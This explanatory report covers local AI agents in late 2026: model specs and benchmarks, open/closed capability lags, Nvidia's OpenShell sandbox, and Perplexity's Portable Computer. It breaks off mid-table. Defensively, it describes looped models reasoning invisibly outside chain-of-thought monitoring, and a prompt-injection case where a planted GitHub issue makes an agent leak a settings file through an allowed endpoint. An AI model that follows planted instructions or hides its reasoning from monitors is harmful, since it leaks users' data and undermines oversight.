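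Inkling 2 Mini is the only one of the four models that is both available and small enough for an ordinary laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports that it has 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion of them active. It accepts text and images and has a context window of up to a million tokens. The company recommends it for coding, computer use and other agent work.

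Most language models pass each token through every layer once. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and runs the middle 12 three times, so each token goes through 48 processing steps, according to TrustList's *Inkling 2 Mini*, which draws on the model card. The repeated steps use the same weights, so the model in effect gets some of the depth of a larger one without needing more memory to store weights.

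Looping doesn't save time in the same way, because the chip generally has to read the looped weights again on each pass. Thinking Machines counts these repeated reads in its speed estimates. The model therefore runs at about the speed of one with 5.4 billion active parameters, not 3.4 billion, which is still much faster than a dense model of the same total size. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) notes that the download includes a draft model to increase speed further.

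The official Inkling 2 Mini file is about 20 GB. Thinking Machines lists a DGX Spark or an Apple computer with 32 GB of memory as sufficient, and Ollama, a popular program for running local models, gives the same minimum for a Mac on its *inkling-2-mini* download page. RigBase's *Can my rig run Inkling 2 Mini?* (2026) reports that owners have run the model with less memory. A version rounded to about 3 bits ran at 20.8 tokens per second on a 16 GB graphics card, and an RTX 4090, which has 24 GB, reached 59.7 without drafting.

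Thinking Machines reports that the model solved 48.2 per cent of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and scored 46.5 per cent on the Vals Index. It says both scores are higher than those of any other open model with under 100 billion parameters. However, it notes on its chart of coding scores that the test setups vary from model to model, which makes small leads hard to trust.

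Independent testing produced slightly less favourable results. The company Artificial Analysis has an Intelligence Index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports a score of 20 for the model, level with Qwen3.8 27B. Thinking Machines says that looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens, but in this test it used roughly 152,000 per task, about 38 per cent more than Qwen's 110,000. It was still four times as fast, at 9 minutes per task. These times were measured on cloud services, and at the RTX 4090's speed, generating 152,000 tokens would take 42 minutes.

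More looping also means more reasoning that nobody can read. Developers monitor models partly through the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and a looped model can do some of that reasoning inside its layers. Thinking Machines tested this on a research version with an adjustable number of passes. It estimated that, without writing anything down, the model could complete tasks that take a person 16 seconds when it used one pass and 37 seconds when it used three. With more passes, the written reasoning became shorter but stayed legible, and the model was no more prone to sabotage in the company's tests. A 37-second task involves little hidden reasoning, but performance on one test of step-by-step reasoning kept rising up to ten passes, twice as many as the model had trained with. The company has also released the research version, so others can check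 these results, which they could not do with a closed model.

### Muse Spark Open

Muse Spark Open is by far the largest of the four. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. It handles text and images, has a million-token context, and was built for coding and multi-step agent tasks. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes it as the open release of a model that Meta already offered as Muse Spark 1.2. Meta also released some of the code, namely fast routines for running the model on graphics chips and support for training it further, which is enough to adapt the model but not to rebuild it.

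Nvidia advertises the model for eight DGX Sparks, but Meta launched it on a smaller system of two Mac Studios. With the M5 Ultra chip and the largest memory option, each Mac has 512 GB, so two have the same 1,024 GB as Nvidia's cluster. Their combined memory bandwidth is slightly higher, at 2.4 terabytes per second against 2.2, and there are fewer machines to connect. At 4 bits, the weights might fit on one Mac with some room for the context, although Meta doesn't advertise this.

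Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because of the open release, and that the model met its thresholds. Meta had not yet published the full evaluation report when it released the weights on 15 October. Kitson (2026) notes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta is keeping its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself.

### Whether "frontier-class" holds

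Delgado promises that eight DGX Sparks running Muse Spark Open will give "a completely local, frontier-class experience". The frontier usually means the best AI models at a given time. "Frontier-class" has no agreed meaning, but one way to judge the claim is by how long ago the best closed models were as good as Muse Spark Open.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag. Raschka takes an open model's score on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's scale for comparing models over time, and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high. On 3 December the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows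 by a day every day until a better open model comes out.

American open models are further behind. The best of them on this index, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had matched 177 days earlier, in June. Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, the same day as Nvidia's announcement, so by then Meta no longer had the most capable American open model. Muse Spark Open scores no higher than Ergo on the index, so it must be at least about six months behind.

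An earlier ranking is consistent with that. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on 5 November, Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on the Intelligence Index, enough to make it the best open model from outside China once its weights were released. Meta's Muse Spark Open therefore scored lower, unless Artificial Analysis had not yet ranked it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of faster, cheaper models, also scored 31 at its high setting.

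So Muse Spark Open is not a frontier model by the standards of December 2026. It is "frontier-class" only in the looser sense that it is very large and can do much of what the best models could do in the first half of the year. Users could also lose some quality to quantisation, because a cluster of eight can't hold the model at 16 bits. The cluster isn't tied to Meta's model, though. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would need about 550 GB at 4 bits, so the cluster should be able to run it too if the software supports it.

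Other measurements of the gap between the best open and closed models give somewhat different results. The research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own capabilities index, with a score gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks models can complete, measured in human working time. In September it also put the best open model only three points behind the closed leader on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in that index, so the three-point gap isn't comparable with the November scores.

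The lag is longer for some skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model at computer security, was at the level closed models had reached more than half a year earlier. The choice of test matters even more. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and estimated a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with secret ones. One likely reason is that public questions get into training data, or that developers tune their models to well-known tests, and that this raises open models' scores more. If so, the three-month lag in Raschka's comparison is probably too low for work that doesn't resemble a benchmark. Companies may also have stronger closed models that they haven't released, which public rankings don't count.

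### How far one desktop falls short

These lags are all for models that need a cluster or a data centre. The gap is wider for the much smaller models that can run on a single laptop or small desktop. The scores below are all from the Intelligence Index in November and early December. Those for K2 Horizon, MiniCPM5 and Muse Glimmer come from Artificial Analysis' article on MiniCPM5 (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index |
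|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | not given | not given | 31 |
| GPT-6 Luna, closed | not public | not public | 28 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 5.4 billion, with looping | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| K2 Horizon MoVA | 36 billion | about 4 billion | 14 |
| MiniCPM5 | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 11 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 billion | 6 |

The best open models, which are Chinese, score above 31, more than 11 points ahead of the best laptop-sized ones. That gap is larger than the one between Muse Glimmer and K2 Horizon. GPT-6 Luna, a cheap cloud model, also scores 8 points higher than Inkling 2 Mini. Models with low scores may still handle everyday requests, because Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists mostly very hard tests, including research-level physics and long programming jobs. But agents are meant for long jobs with many steps,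 so these tests are relevant to them.

Small models are improving quickly. The first Inkling Small scored 13, and the laptop-sized sibling of its successor scores 20. A machine with 128 GB, such as a DGX Spark, can hold much larger models than those in the table, up to around 200 billion parameters at 4 bits. Some of these may well score above 20, which would narrow the gap for a DGX Spark but not for a laptop with 32 GB.

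Factual knowledge is likely to remain a weakness. Thinking Machines found that extra passes through the layers improved reasoning over long texts but not scores on tests of stored facts, which depend mostly on the total number of parameters. On AA-Omniscience, a test that rewards correct answers and penalises made-up ones, MiniCPM5 scored −2 and Qwen3.8 27B −6, so their errors outweighed their correct answers. To compensate, Thinking Machines has the model search the web, and it reports that Inkling 2 Mini leads models of its size at this. Searching makes a small model more useful, but each search sends a query off the machine.

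## How OpenShell limits what an agent can do

An agent that runs directly on a computer starts with the same access as the person who launched it, whichever model it uses. The agent can open that person's files, run programs and use saved keys and passwords. OpenShell can limit this access whether the model runs on a laptop or in the cloud.

### Instructions, training, approvals and sandboxes

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to tell it what not to do. A developer can add a line such as "never open files outside this folder" to the system prompt, the text that a harness places before every request. The model receives this line as ordinary text and usually complies, but it may lose track of the line in a long job or follow a planted instruction instead. If the model then issues a forbidden command, the harness runs it like any other.

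Training affects a model's behavior more broadly than a prompt does, because changing the weights also affects situations that nobody thought to mention. But it doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as intended, and people who download an open model can retrain it to stop refusing requests.

A harness with an approval button pauses before a risky action until the user clicks. This prevents unwanted actions as long as the harness requests approval for the right ones and the user reads the requests. Someone who gets a request every minute will soon click from habit. In its March 2026 post launching OpenShell, Nvidia described supervising an agent through constant approvals as babysitting.

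A sandbox depends much less on the model's choices or the user's attention, because the operating system or a separate program enforces the policy. But it doesn't block harmful actions that the policy permits. An agent with write access to one project can delete everything in it, so backups, training and occasional approvals are still useful.

### Rules outside the agent's process

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code have their own permission checks, but these are part of the harness. Nvidia objects in its launch post that such guardrails run in the same process (a running program with its own memory) that they are meant to guard, so a compromised agent might get around them. OpenShell leaves the harness unchanged and enforces its rules from outside. It enforces some of them through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which every program has to go through to open a file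 or a network connection. A separate program called the supervisor enforces the others.

Nvidia's *OpenShell* describes a system in which each sandbox runs an agent and has its own supervisor, which checks outgoing requests. A program called the gateway creates the sandboxes and manages their policies, on one computer or across a company's whole fleet. A policy prover uses formal logic to check a policy before anyone relies on it. For example, an administrator might require that no agent can write to the company's customer database. The prover either establishes that the permissions follow this rule or finds a specific action that would break it.

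OpenShell's sandbox sets limits before the agent starts. According to Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, which documents the controls as of November 2026, the sandbox first confirms that it has no administrator rights and that the kernel has the features it needs, then closes off folders and system functions. Any program the agent launches inherits these limits, so a script the agent writes for itself has no more access than the agent does.

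In May, according to Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and launched the agent as a restricted child process. By November, the sandbox was sending each connection request over a private channel to a supervisor outside it. In the version that uses Docker, a common program for running software in isolated containers, the agent's container has no network connection of its own, so a program can't get around the rules by ignoring the proxy settings.

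Nvidia claims that a model's output cannot influence this enforcement. That is fair when access is refused, since the kernel blocks a file regardless of what the model writes. The claim is less true of the policy itself, which a person writes and can change. The launch post describes agents that hit a limit, reason about it and propose an update for the user to approve. A misled agent could propose a bad change and give a convincing reason for it.

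### The four layers

The November documentation divides the controls into four layers.

| Layer | What it restricts | Default | Can it change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Folders the agent can read or write | System folders are read-only, the working folder and `/tmp` are writable, and the rest is closed | No, this needs a new sandbox |
| Processes | The agent's rights within the operating system | No administrator rights, and dangerous system functions are off | No, this needs a new sandbox |
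| Network | Addresses the agent's programs can contact | No outgoing connections | Yes |
| Provider credentials | Services the agent can use with the owner's keys | No services | Yes, though the agent may need a restart to pick up a new key |

The file layer uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up access to parts of the disk. Neither the process nor the programs it starts can regain that access, so a user who wants to allow access to another folder has to destroy the sandbox and create a new one. The supervisor allows or blocks each network connection as it is attempted, so it can apply a new rule to the next connection without a restart.

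Nvidia has made the file layer stricter. In May, the *Policy Schema Reference* listed "best effort" as the default setting, which let a sandbox on a computer without Landlock print a warning and start with no Landlock limits on files. In the November version, a sandbox won't start unless OpenShell can apply a basic set of file limits, which requires Linux 6.2 or an equivalent. "Best effort" remains the default for file rules the user adds. If OpenShell can't apply one of these rules, it may skip it and record a high-severity warning. A user who needs every rule to hold can choose "hard requirement", which stops the sandbox from starting if OpenShell can't apply one.

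The process layer runs the agent as an ordinary user, never as the administrator, and switches off its ability to gain more rights later. A filter called seccomp blocks kernel functions that programs rarely need, such as those for attaching drives, loading kernel modules or inspecting another program's memory. Users can't relax this filter, but they can choose which user account the agent runs under. Nvidia recommends a dedicated one, because an account number that the system already uses for something else may give the agent access to files.

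The network layer blocks every connection that the policy doesn't list. The supervisor also checks the IP address behind each listed name. It refuses most addresses on the internal network unless the policy gives the exact host, so a loosely written rule doesn't expose a company's databases. It always refuses ordinary addresses that point back to the sandbox's own machine, so an agent reaches a model on the same computer through a special host name that OpenShell provides.

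### Matching an address with a program

A network rule lists endpoints and programs, and it allows a connection only if both the endpoint and the program are listed. Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies* gives an example for Python's package installer, in which a rule lets two installation programs contact the two sites that host Python packages. If another program in the same sandbox tries to reach those sites, the supervisor blocks the connection unless a different rule allows it.

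OpenShell checks a program's contents as well as its name, because an agent could save its own program under a permitted name. It calculates a fingerprint of the contents, a SHA-256 hash, when it first detects the program running. If the contents later change, the fingerprint no longer matches and the supervisor denies the connection. OpenShell accepts the first version it detects as genuine, so the sandbox has to start with a clean copy.

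The rule can match either the program that opens the connection or one that launched it. If a policy lists the agent's own program, the commands the agent runs can therefore use the same address. Allowing an interpreter has a similar effect because it will run any script it is given. Nvidia's *Isolate AI coding agents like Pi with kernel-level policies*, a guide for owners of a DGX Spark or DGX Station, permits Python and Node to contact the local model, so any Python script the agent writes can contact it too. In such cases, the list of programs adds little to the restriction on addresses.

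For web services, a policy can also limit individual requests. Each web request has a method, which gives the type of action, and a path, which identifies what it acts on. GET normally reads, POST sends something new and DELETE removes something. The *Policy Schema Reference* describes a read-only preset that allows GET and two other harmless methods. A read-write preset also allows POST and two methods that change existing items, but it does not allow DELETE. A policy can also list requests to block even when its other rules allow them. Nvidia's example gives an agent read-write access to the code-hosting site GitHub but stops it from submitting reviews or changing the settings that protect a project's main version.

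Some services specify the action in the body of the request, so reading and deleting use the same method and path. GitHub has an interface like this, which uses a format called GraphQL, alongside its ordinary one. OpenShell can read GraphQL requests and apply separate rules to them. A policy meant to confine an agent to one GitHub project has to cover both interfaces.

### Keys the agent never holds

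Many services require a secret key with each request. An agent that holds the key could print it in a log or send it to somebody else. OpenShell gives the agent a meaningless string as a placeholder instead. According to Nvidia's guide to providers, the agent puts the placeholder in its request, and the proxy replaces it with the real key before passing the request on. If a planted instruction gets the agent to reveal its key, the attacker gets only the placeholder, which is useless outside the sandbox.

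The proxy has to read the request to make the swap, but nearly all web traffic is encrypted. OpenShell therefore creates a certificate authority for each sandbox, which the programs inside trust, and uses it to decrypt their traffic on the user's machine. It then encrypts the traffic again before sending it to the service. A policy can turn off decryption for an address, but then OpenShell can't insert a key or apply request rules there.

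A short file called a provider profile lists where OpenShell may send a key. In May, the addresses in a profile did not yet restrict which outgoing requests could receive the key, and Nvidia's *Providers v2* listed that restriction as future work. By November, the proxy inserted a key only into requests that matched the hosts, ports and paths in the profile. Placeholders still don't stop the agent from using the account. If the key allows its holder to delete customer records and the policy permits the request, the agent can delete them without seeing the key.

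### Asking for more access

When an agent tries to connect to an address that isn't in the policy, OpenShell blocks the connection and shows the request in a terminal window, where the user can approve it. If the user approves, OpenShell adds the address to the running sandbox's policy, and the agent can try again.

This differs from an ordinary approval button because the agent works without interruption inside its limits and the user sees only requests to go beyond them. Each approval also covers later connections that match the new rule. It stays in force after a restart and ends only when the user destroys the sandbox or edits the policy. Someone who approves an address for one download may have forgotten about it by the time the agent uses it for something else. *Customize Sandbox Policies* describes a global policy that replaces the policies of all sandboxes and blocks changes to individual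 ones, so a company can prevent an employee from widening the limits on a single laptop.

### A coding agent confined to one repository

Delgado gives no policy for the example of a coding agent that may work in only one project. Such a project is usually a repository, a folder of code together with the history of its changes. A policy for it in the format of the *Policy Schema Reference* could look like the following, for an invented company called Acme with a project called "shop":

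```yaml
version: 1
filesystem_policy:
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]
  read_write: [/sandbox, /tmp]
network_policies:
  shop_on_github:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
        port: 443
        enforcement: enforce
        protocol: rest
        rules:
          - allow:
              path: "/repos/acme/shop/**"
              method: GET
          - allow:
              path: "/repos/acme/shop/issues"
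              method: POST
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/curl
```

The first half lets the agent read the system's programs and settings and write in two folders. The second half lets one program, the download tool curl, contact GitHub only to read anything about the project "shop" and to open new issues, which are the notes that developers use to report bugs. The addresses of the model and the GitHub key would come from provider profiles, which add their own permissions to the policy, so the developer should check the combined result and not only this file.

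An agent can edit files in the repository without asking the user. In Nvidia's instructions for Pi, an open-source coding agent, OpenShell copies the project into `/sandbox`, the agent edits the copy, and the developer copies the changes back when they look right. Working on a copy gives some protection against bad edits, but the sandbox no longer limits the new code once the developer runs it elsewhere, so the code is worth reading first. The agent can also run the project's tests, unless they need to download something. Nvidia had to install two search tools in Pi's sandbox beforehand because the default policy would have blocked Pi from downloading them.

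Suppose a developer keeps the login key for a server in a hidden folder in the home directory. The policy doesn't list that folder, so the kernel blocks the agent from opening it. OpenShell also hasn't copied the key into the sandbox. When it copies the project, it skips files that the project's settings tell the version-control program to ignore, where developers often keep passwords. However, the agent can read a key saved among the project's ordinary files.

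Nvidia's instructions include a test that owners can repeat to see how OpenShell blocks an unlisted address. The owner asks Pi to fetch a page from example.com, and Pi reports a connection error. OpenShell's log gives the policy as the reason. The owner then allows a GitHub address that serves public files, and Pi can fetch a file from it without a restart. A policy can easily become broader than its purpose. The new rule, for example, gives Pi read-write access to the whole GitHub host, though Pi only needs to read one file from one project.

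**Sending data to a permitted address.** The agent reads the project's issues, including one in which a stranger tells it to post the contents of a settings file. If the model follows that instruction, it uses curl to open a new issue containing the file's contents. OpenShell passes the request on because the host, port, program, method and path all match the policy. Its rules for ordinary web requests don't check whether the text is confidential. If the project is public, anyone can then read the file's contents.

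The main limit of OpenShell, and of sandboxes generally, is that an agent can leak data to any host it can reach. The *Best Practices* guide calls each allowed endpoint "a potential data exfiltration path" and notes that an agent can send out files, credentials or its conversation history. An Nvidia blog post from the preview period was less careful and claimed that an agent cannot leak credentials or private data "even if compromised". The post later adds that the agent can't move data out of its sandbox unless the policy allows it, but nearly every useful policy allows some data out.

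The developer could block the leak in the example by removing the second rule, so that the agent can read issues but not write them. Read requests also send a little text to the server, so read-only access reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. The surest protection is to keep confidential files out of the sandbox, which is practical for a coding project but much harder for an assistant that has to go through someone's mail and documents.

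### Rules that log but do not block

Two lines in the policy above are easy to leave out. Without `protocol: rest`, OpenShell checks only the host, port and program, so the agent can send GitHub any type of request. Without `enforcement: enforce`, OpenShell applies request rules in its default mode, audit, which logs violations but forwards the requests anyway. With `enforce`, OpenShell blocks a request that breaks the rules and returns an error to the agent.

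Audit mode applies only to requests to addresses that the policy already permits, and OpenShell still blocks unlisted addresses. Nvidia recommends starting in audit mode, reading the log for a while and switching to "enforce" once the rules fit the work, because a slightly wrong rule would otherwise break the agent's job. This is sensible advice for a team that reads its logs, but other teams may leave the policy in audit mode and believe that it protects them.

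The longest example in Nvidia's own *Policy Schema Reference* shows how this can happen. It labels an agent's access to GitHub and to npm, a public collection of JavaScript packages, as read-only, but only the GitHub entry has the line that enforces this. Under the November default, an attempt to publish to npm would therefore reach the site.

### From the privacy router to version 0.1

OpenShell changed considerably between March and December 2026, especially in how it handles requests to models. Its main parts at launch were the sandbox, the policy engine and a "privacy router". Nvidia said the router would keep sensitive material on the device with open models, and would use stronger cloud models such as Claude and GPT only when the owner's policy allowed it. This addressed the problem that an agent may be safe to run locally for one document but need a better model for another.

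The April edition of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* describes how the agent sent its model requests to a special address, `inference.local`. OpenShell removed any key the agent had supplied, added the real one and forwarded the request to the model the owner had configured. This happened before the policy engine evaluated the connection. No step in that description checks whether the text is sensitive. The router took control of the destination away from the agent, but the owner still had to decide which model was suitable for which work.

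By June, Nvidia's documentation listed "inference" as the fourth layer, alongside files, network and processes, and described it as rerouting model requests to controlled destinations. On OpenShell's Python Package Index page that month, Nvidia labelled it alpha software for one developer on one machine and told users to "expect rough edges".

Version 0.1 dropped this arrangement. Custom provider profiles had replaced managed inference routing, according to an Nvidia change note of 19 October. The agent now contacts a model's address directly, as it would any other service, and the supervisor checks the connection against the policy and inserts the key. For Pi, the profile permits only the address of the model server on the owner's hardware. The agent can't use a cloud model unless the owner lists one.

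The new design is simpler because model requests no longer skip the policy engine. OpenShell now controls only whether an agent may contact a cloud model, while the harness or a separate routing program selects the model for each request. If a policy permits both a local and a cloud model, the harness may send a confidential document to either. People who remember the March announcement may expect OpenShell to make that choice, so they would need to check how their agent handles it.

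The November documentation covers version 0.1.7, and Nvidia promises a stable release schedule from the 0.1 series on. Nvidia has also been extending OpenShell to company data centres. In October, Gibson (2026), in *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, reported on a design that combines OpenShell with Nvidia's server hardware. According to 杨 (2026), in *英伟达推出OpenShell，并免费开放给行业*, Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared OpenShell to a three-point seat belt at the December conference and announced that the industry could use it for free. This changed little, since Nvidia had released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence in March. More notably, 杨 also reports that Nvidia has contributed OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which looks after many widely used open-source projects. That could in time give other companies a say in its development.

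### The Windows version

Landlock and seccomp are parts of the Linux kernel, and Windows has neither. The controls described so far therefore apply to a DGX Spark, which runs Linux, but not automatically to an RTX Spark laptop, which ships with Windows. In June, Nvidia announced that it was working with Microsoft on a Windows version of OpenShell, built on Microsoft eXecution Containers (MXC). The beta for Perplexity's Windows app presumably uses this version.

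MXC lets a program describe a sandbox in a standard format, then creates it using the operating system's isolation features. According to *Microsoft eXecution Container (MXC)*, an entry on a personal website, the default on Windows is a process container based on AppContainer, which Windows also uses to confine apps from its store. MXC has rules for files, with separate lists of readable and writable folders, and for outgoing network connections. It also has rules for the clipboard and the display, which the four layers described in the Linux documentation don't include. These rules matter on a laptop, where a user may have just copied a password.

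OpenShell runs on top of this and, according to Nvidia's June description, adds inference routing, tools for creating and managing policies, and a function that obscures personal information. That description predates version 0.1, so the current Windows version may no longer have the routing. The general approach carries over to Windows because MXC enforces limits from outside the agent and can work with a proxy, which OpenShell needs for request rules and placeholders. Details that depend on the Linux kernel don't carry over, including the Landlock baseline, the refusal to start without it, the seccomp filter and the rule that a container has no network of its own. Windows may have equivalents for some of these, but a buyer can't assume that its defaults match those in the Linux documentation.

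SC Media's *Microsoft introduces execution containers for AI agents* reported in June that MXC would first come only to the Pro and Enterprise editions of Windows 11, from version 24H2. Windows users can also run agents in Linux through Microsoft's Windows Subsystem for Linux, which Nvidia already supports for NemoClaw, its package for setting up agents in OpenShell. The agent then runs on a Linux kernel, so the Linux controls can apply if that kernel is recent enough. This setup may be less convenient for an agent meant to work with Windows programs.

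On the code's public page, Microsoft calls MXC an early preview and expects the underlying sandboxes to change. Crabbox is a developer tool that can run commands in MXC. Its manual, *Microsoft Execution Containers Provider*, repeats Microsoft's warning that the policies MXC generates can be too permissive, and therefore advises users not to rely on MXC as a security boundary for production work yet. These warnings date from the preview, and Microsoft may have tightened the policies since.

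### Outside assessments

Nvidia's documentation explains the risks of each setting openly and in detail, and owners can check some of its claims themselves, as with the blocked request to example.com. But that test shows only that the rule works when an agent makes an ordinary request. To measure how well OpenShell resists attack, testers would have to try hard to defeat it, using several agents and realistic policies, and report how much data got out. They should count leaks through permitted addresses separately, because those can happen even if the software has no faults.

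*OpenShell Redraws the Agent Control Plane*, by the technology analyst firm Futurum Group, gives less weight to OpenShell's architecture than to its ability to run competitors' agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, without changes. Futurum Group argues that if companies adopt OpenShell as their standard, Nvidia will control the boundary around agents that use other companies' models. It also expects cloud providers, which already have their own controls, to have about a year to catch up.

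杨 reports that hundreds of organisations, including Anthropic, are adopting OpenShell. The figure comes from Boitano's talk, and adoption can mean anything from a trial to daily use. Wide use helps security over time because more people read the code and report problems. In December 2026, version 0.1 was less than three months old, going by the date of Nvidia's change note. Its Windows counterpart depended on a sandbox that Microsoft had introduced only that June.

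## Perplexity's Portable Computer and its calls to cloud models

Nvidia's December announcement gave Perplexity's Portable Computer the most prominence among the agents that were getting OpenShell. Portable Computer runs a model on the user's machine and, if the user agrees, sends single steps of a task to a stronger model in the cloud. Two other Perplexity agents have very similar names, but both depend on cloud models.

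### Computer, Personal Computer and Portable Computer

Perplexity launched Computer, an AI agent, in February 2026. The user describes a result, such as a research report or a small web application, and the agent splits the work into parts and assigns them to different models. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch it could use 19 models, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 directing the work, and that it was available only to subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan. Computer runs in Perplexity's cloud and uses credits. Fortune compared it with OpenClaw, an agent that people often run on a separate machine with deep access to files and settings. Computer's users don't have to give an AI that much control over their own device.

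Personal Computer gave a similar agent access to the files and apps on a Mac. Perplexity offered it by invitation in March and released it in April, according to Android Authority's *Perplexity can now split your tasks between the cloud and local AI* (2026). The agent works on the user's desktop, but its models run in data centres. C# Corner's *Perplexity AI Launches “Personal Computer”* lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 for reasoning and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for research, none of which users can download. When the agent reads a contract on the Mac, it has to send the text the model needs to a data centre. The app logs the agent's actions, which helps anyone checking them later but doesn't prevent the transfer.

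Portable Computer, released on 25 August, puts the model on the user's machine as well. Perplexity designed the first version mainly for the DGX Spark. A week later, the company added Hybrid Compute to its Mac app. *Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) describes Hybrid Compute as a kind of dispatcher. A cloud model plans the job, does the research and heavy reasoning, and passes anything that touches private files to a smaller model on the Mac. Portable Computer does the reverse, with a local model that directs the work and can call a cloud model when needed.

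| Product | Release | Where the models run | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | February 2026 | Cloud | Perplexity's servers |
| Personal Computer | April 2026, after an invitation-only period | Cloud, with access to local files and apps | Mac |
| Portable Computer | 25 August 2026 | User's machine, with optional steps in the cloud | Linux or Windows machine with Nvidia hardware |
| Hybrid Compute | 1 September 2026 | Cloud model in charge, local model for private material | Mac with an Apple chip |

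### How a task runs on the machine

People who want a local agent usually have to assemble it from a model, a server program to run it, and a harness. The hardware news site HotHardware explains that Perplexity combines these in one download, so users don't need to know what they are. The download also includes tools, connectors to online accounts and a sandbox.

At a press briefing, Perplexity showed the agent searching an investor's folder of tax forms and investment documents for unnecessary fees. The agent's orchestrator receives the request and directs the work. Its planner breaks the request into steps, such as listing the documents, reading each one, comparing the fees and writing a summary. The steps go into a task queue, so a long job can continue while the user does something else. For each step, the tool router selects a tool, such as one that reads a file or runs a calculation.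 The agent also has a local search index, a stored record of the words and topics in each file. It can use the index to find the documents that mention a certain fund without having the model read the rest.

Nuñez reports that the agent reviewed each document and flagged the fees while the app's cloud credit counter stayed at zero. This shows that the parts work together on a DGX Spark, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because Perplexity chose the task and the documents.

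In a second demonstration, the agent analysed a startup's customer data locally, then posted the result to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so its conclusions left the machine. The agent also has connectors for Microsoft Word, Google Drive, Gmail and GitHub, according to Tom's Hardware's *Perplexity’s local AI agent comes to Windows*. The Windows version added recurring scheduled tasks and support for local MCP servers. These servers are small programs that let an agent use a desktop app's functions through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol.

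Users can choose between two local models, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B and Perplexity's PPLX 27B. Perplexity made PPLX 27B by training the Qwen model further inside the company's harness, with the tools and instructions it would later use. Perplexity also added multi-token prediction to make PPLX 27B faster.

A dense model of this size runs slowly on a DGX Spark, generating at most about 20 tokens per second without drafting. TechSpot reported that in August Perplexity was also working on a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, which has 30 billion parameters, of which only 3 billion are active. Its maximum speed on the same machine is about nine times higher, but it may well be less capable per token, so the gain in finished work would probably be smaller. Perplexity said in August that support was coming soon, but it is unconfirmed whether it has arrived.

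According to Tom's Guide's *Perplexity's new local-first AI runs on your PC*, users can also connect their own model and server. Perplexity wasn't building a version that runs across several DGX Sparks, but users might get around this by connecting to a cluster that makes a large model available at a network address. They would still be using a harness that Perplexity had adjusted for much smaller models.

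### Keeping the work under 100,000 tokens

Qwen 3.8 27B can accept about 260,000 tokens, but Perplexity found that its performance starts to decline beyond 100,000, a length agents reach quickly. A model can accept a very long text and still miss a detail in it or lose track of the user's request.

Perplexity argued in a research paper published with the launch that most harnesses assume a frontier model that can cope with this. Perplexity's own harness starts with a short system prompt and a small set of core tools. It gets further abilities from skills, which are folders of instructions and other files for a type of work, such as data science or online research. The harness loads a skill when a task needs it and removes it afterwards, so instructions for writing a financial model don't take up space while the agent is sorting email.

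Perplexity also rebuilt connectors such as those for Gmail and GitHub as compact command-line tools, which the model runs by writing a short command. These tools replaced MCP servers, which normally give the model a description of each function, including the format of every input. A connector with 40 functions and 300 tokens per description would add 12,000 tokens to the model's context before it started work. That is an eighth of the space in which Qwen works well, and several connectors could easily use up half. With a command-line tool, the context only needs to list the command, and the model can look up the details when it needs them.

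For long jobs the harness uses context compaction, which SiliconANGLE's *Perplexity AI launches Portable Computer on-device AI agent* (2026) describes as summarising a lengthy prompt to bring it below 100,000 tokens. After the agent has read 60 account statements, for instance, a summary might keep the total fees for each account but omit the individual charges. If a later step depends on the date of one charge, the agent has to detect that the date is missing and reopen the statement, which is still on the disk. An early mistake can also remain in the summary after the text that would have exposed it is gone.

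Perplexity added automatic checks that monitor a task's progress and verify the answer. These should help with some errors, such as a missing file or a calculation that failed to run. But if the 27-billion-parameter model checks its own reasoning, it may repeat its mistakes.

Designing the model and harness together seems a sensible way to address a small model's weaknesses, and Perplexity's harness did better than two open-source ones in the company's own test. But it also makes the agent's quality depend on particular models. A user who connects a different model loses the benefit of the training Perplexity did for PPLX 27B.

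### What a user needs

Portable Computer requires a subscription even though the model runs on the subscriber's hardware. At launch, Perplexity offered it with the Pro and Max plans and the two corresponding enterprise plans. Work done locally uses no credits.

| Hardware | Operating system | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
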